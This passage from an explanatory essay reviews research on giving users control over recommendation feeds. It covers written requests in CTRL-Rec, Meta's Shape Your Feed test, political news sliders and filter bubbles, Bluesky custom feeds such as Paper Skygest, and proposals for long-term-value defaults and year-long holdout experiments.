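| Thriller | 0.1 and 0 | 0.08 | 0.9 | **0.92** | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Noisy cooking comedy | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.74 | **0.95** | 1.30 |
| Quiet restaurant drama | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.86 | **1.32** |

Each weight puts a different film first. At a weight of 0.2, the viewer gets another thriller and may conclude that the text box does nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could let users set the weight, which would give them far more meaningful control.

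Adding a term to the score also can't guarantee an exclusion. One of the researchers' examples is "Never recommend me war movies", but a war film with a high enough engagement score could still rank first. They mention a cut-off as an alternative, which suits the word "never" much better.

In their experiments, the researchers combined each film's positions in two rankings, one by engagement and one by fit with the request, because this worked better than combining the raw scores. They gave the request ranking a weight of 0.995. They describe the method as interpolation, which implies that the two weights add up to 1. If so, moving up one place in the request ranking counted as much as moving up 199 places in the engagement ranking. A company that sells advertising might give the request less weight.

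#### What 19 film enthusiasts thought

Carroll and colleagues tested CTRL-Rec on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for recommendations with genre and decade filters, which Letterboxd's users already know, and eight minutes with the same filters plus a box for written requests.

| | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
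| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Control over recommendations (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant, but the last one isn't, and the researchers conclude that written requests improved control without reducing engagement. However, nineteen people are too few to rule out a modest fall in engagement, and marking a film as interesting is different from watching it. The participants were also people who rate films for fun, and their only task for eight minutes was to adjust their recommendations. The study is good evidence that written requests help people who want to make them, but it doesn't show how many people want to.

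Vague requests were useful. One participant began with a detailed description, then decided, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want", and deliberately left her request loose. Another knew the "vibe" they wanted but couldn't have named a genre. Someone browsing for a film may prefer a system that interprets requests loosely, though ambiguity is a problem for someone who needs a topic removed.

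### Testing requests on a live feed

Xu and colleagues describe Shape Your Feed, a system that Meta has tested on ordinary users of one of its apps, which they don't name. The system keeps a written profile of what each user wants and doesn't want. Users can type or speak their requests, or tap buttons. A language model merges similar requests, removes contradictory ones and adds related interests, so the profile can include some the user never mentioned.

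A smaller language model then compares the profile with a batch of candidate posts. The system removes any post whose fit falls below a threshold and orders the rest by:

final score = *α* × fit with the profile + (1 − *α*) × predicted engagement

The removal step excludes any post below the threshold, however high its predicted engagement, which the sum in CTRL-Rec does not do. It still depends on the model recognising the post. Xu and colleagues report that the model agreed with human reviewers on 95.8 per cent of 1,029 examples, but so few examples matched the profile that labelling every one "no match" would have scored about 91.5 per cent. The published error rates imply that about 87 examples matched, and that the model found 65 of them and wrongly picked out another 21.

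Meta's ordinary ranking models did much worse at this task, which is the best argument for asking users what they want. The models predicted that users would be almost equally likely to press "Show less" on posts that matched their stated preferences and on posts that didn't.

#### What the live test measured

The live test ran for several months on adults in the United States and Canada and did not include typed or spoken requests. When users gave feedback on a post, they saw buttons offering reasons a language model had written for that post, alongside standard ones such as "spam". They chose the tailored reasons 76 per cent of the time. To separate the effect of the buttons from that of the ranking, Meta also gave some users the new buttons but did not let the new system use their answers to change the feed.

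| Change compared with the ordinary feed | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Measure of new interests taken up | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

People pressed better buttons more often, but their feeds didn't improve until the system acted on their answers. The number of people who have used a platform's new control therefore doesn't show whether it improves their feeds.

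The improvements are small. Users still disliked about 973 of every 1,000 posts they would otherwise have disliked. The averages presumably include many people who never pressed a button, so the effect on those who did may be much larger, but Xu and colleagues don't give a separate figure. They also mention that the test outlasted the system's "memory retention window", so requests seem to expire eventually. A user who noticed the topic returning might think the control had never worked.

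Few people volunteer feedback, as Xu and colleagues admit, and those who don't will mostly get the ordinary ranking. The researchers propose asking people about their preferences when their habits seem to be changing, and using what the system learns from users who give feedback to guess what the others want. Asking is reasonable if it doesn't happen every day, but guessing means inferring what people want again, which is the problem the system was meant to solve.

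### Whether people narrow their own feeds

YouTube defended its weak controls by warning of echo chambers. If people can choose exactly the news they like, they may never see anything they disagree with. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2021 in which 102 Americans used a political news recommender for about an hour. Each participant voted 30 articles up or down.

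Half the participants could also see what the system had inferred about them. A page of sliders showed the political leaning of their recommendations on each of 11 topics, such as abortion and taxes, and how much of each topic they were getting. Moving a slider changed the recommendations immediately. The sliders strongly influenced the recommendations because 60 per cent of each article's score depended on how well it matched the person's settings. The other 40 per cent came from a prediction of the person's vote.

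The researchers measured diversity with the same kind of entropy that Holtz and colleagues used for podcasts. Articles came in five political categories, from very liberal (−2) to very conservative (+2). If *p* is a category's share of a person's top 200 recommendations, then:

diversity = −Σ *p* × ln *p* / ln 5

A diversity score of 1 means a feed has equal shares of all five categories, and 0 means it has only one. The score fell by 0.17 among people with the sliders and by 0.16 among people without them. People without the sliders narrowed their feeds about as much by voting, so withholding the sliders would not have protected people from an echo chamber.

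The sliders did change how extreme the recommendations were. People whose recommendations started out fairly or very partisan used the sliders to move towards the centre, more than similar people who could only vote. Among those who started with the mildest recommendations, the sliders led to more extreme ones. The researchers suggest that people may be looking for a level of partisanship that suits them. These findings are tentative, because each subgroup had only about 17 people and none of the three differences passes the researchers' stricter threshold, which allows for testing four hypotheses on each measure.

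The design of the sliders may explain part of the lost diversity. A slider for political leaning sets the average leaning of the articles shown. Someone who wants balanced coverage of taxes would move it to the middle, and the system could then show only centrist articles, which would score 0 for diversity. An even mix of very liberal and very conservative articles has the same average but scores 0.43. Participants had no way to ask for that mix. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues suggest adding a way to do so, although they worry about complicating the page, and people with the sliders already reported enjoying the system somewhat less.

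Users could easily ask for a mix in writing ("both sides on taxes, please"), but CTRL-Rec can't yet follow instructions about the whole feed, such as half of one thing and half of another, because it scores items one at a time. Some people will ask for one side only, and Milli and colleagues found that a feed built from users' stated preferences was less angry but possibly more one-sided. Adults are entitled to choose that, but they should at least know they are doing it, and many people in the news experiment didn't. Participants without the sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse news, then became much less sure when the researchers showed them a chart of what they had been given.

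### Letting somebody else run the feed

With all these controls, the platform still decides how to interpret a request and how much weight to give it. Bluesky, a social network similar to X with about 40 million users in October 2025, lets anyone build a feed and offer it to everyone else. Users pin the feeds they like and swipe between them.

When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed provider's server. The server returns an ordered list of posts, and Bluesky displays them. The provider can use any rule to choose and order the posts.

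In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) describe a feed they built for people who want to read about research. It collects Bluesky posts that link to academic papers or contain at least three keywords typical of paper announcements. Each user sees the posts from accounts they follow, newest first. One user, whose main feed had "descended into full politics", wrote that Paper Skygest made Bluesky useful again for keeping up with research.

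About 1,000 people a day used the feed between March and September 2025. Roughly half of those who got past the introductory visits hardly came back after the first week, while the others were using it nearly as much 16 weeks later. Losing half the users isn't necessarily a failure, since people have to try a feed to find out whether it suits them, and they lost nothing by leaving.

Greenwood and Garg also compared what 796 users liked in the weeks before and after they first opened the feed. The share of likes that went to posts about papers rose by 3.5 percentage points. Some of that increase might have happened without the feed, because the researchers didn't assign users to it at random, and someone who looks for a research feed has probably just decided to read more research.

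#### What a choice of provider solves

Paper Skygest doesn't sell advertising, so its makers gain nothing from keeping people scrolling. They have published its code, and the feed's rule is simple enough to understand without reading the code. A user who dislikes the feed can remove it and keep their account, their followers and every other feed. On most networks, a user who dislikes the ranking must either accept the one alternative the company offers or leave the network and lose their connections there.

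Users still have to trust the provider. Paper Skygest won't show a post about a new paper if the post has no link and only two of the keywords, so Greenwood and Garg decide what counts as "research", just as Instagram decides what counts as "snowboarding". Every provider also learns which accounts open its feed and when. Greenwood and Garg, who record visits for research, tell users about it and let them opt out, but a less scrupulous provider might do neither.

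Running a feed also takes money and effort. Greenwood and Garg built a first version in less than two days, but it was slow and could serve only a few people at once. Building a version that could handle many users took months, with free computing from Amazon. If a volunteer who runs a feed loses interest, thousands of users can end up with an empty tab.

Bluesky removes posts that break its rules before displaying a provider's list, so no custom feed can bring back a post that Bluesky has blocked. Choosing a provider therefore gives users control over ranking but not over removal. This limit is probably unavoidable, because Bluesky has to obey the law whoever does the ranking.

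The model also depends on a platform being willing to open itself up, which Facebook and TikTok have not done to this extent. It takes more effort to use than a text box, because users have to know that custom feeds exist, find a good one and remember to open it. Paper Skygest spread almost entirely by word of mouth among people who already followed academics.

### Defaults and year-long tests

Better controls don't help people who never use them, so Moehring and colleagues combine user choice with rules about what platforms should do for everyone else. They want platforms to aim for long-term user value instead of the most clicks this quarter. Long-term user value means roughly that people are satisfied with the service and better off for using it over months and years.

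They would require platforms to offer at least one recommender that pursues that aim. Platforms would also have to let people list types of items they want recommended or blocked, and to honour the list, so merely adding a small penalty to a blocked topic would not comply.

Moehring and colleagues' first set of proposals, written with American law in mind, would give minors a recommender designed for long-term value by default. A platform that didn't know enough about what benefits minors would have to give them a feed without personalisation. Only the second set, for countries outside the United States, extends the long-term default to adults.

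A company could comply with much of these proposals by calling its existing goal "long-term value". YouTube already describes its aim as long-term satisfaction and closely links satisfaction with repeat visits. The proposals would partly address this by requiring platforms to publish how they measure long-term value and which measures they use to judge the teams that design the ranking. Outsiders could then see if a company told the public it valued well-being but rewarded its engineers for minutes watched.

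The proposals also call for platforms to run holdout experiments continuously. In each one, a platform would keep some users on the old design for at least 12 months while everyone else received its changes, then compare the two groups. It would publish the combined results and submit the experiments to an independent audit.

Suppose a platform makes 20 changes in a year, and each looks like a success because it raises viewing by 0.2 per cent in a two-week test. Comparison with a holdout group that received none of the changes could show that people who received all 20 watch about 4 per cent more but are less likely to say the time was worthwhile. Facebook's experience supports testing for longer, because removing its quality terms looked good after a month but bad after two years.

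A holdout measures the combined effect of a year's changes, so it's hard to tell which one caused the harm. It may also understate the effect, because creators adapt their posts to the new ranking and people in the holdout group see those posts too.

The more serious objection is about safety. Chase Nasca was in a group from which TikTok withheld changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful videos. Requiring platforms to withhold every change from some users for a year would create many more such groups. Changes intended to prevent self-harm should be exempt, or the platform should have to end the holdout as soon as evidence shows they work. Most changes to a feed don't have that purpose, and leaving some people without the latest version of autoplay for a year is unlikely to hurt them.
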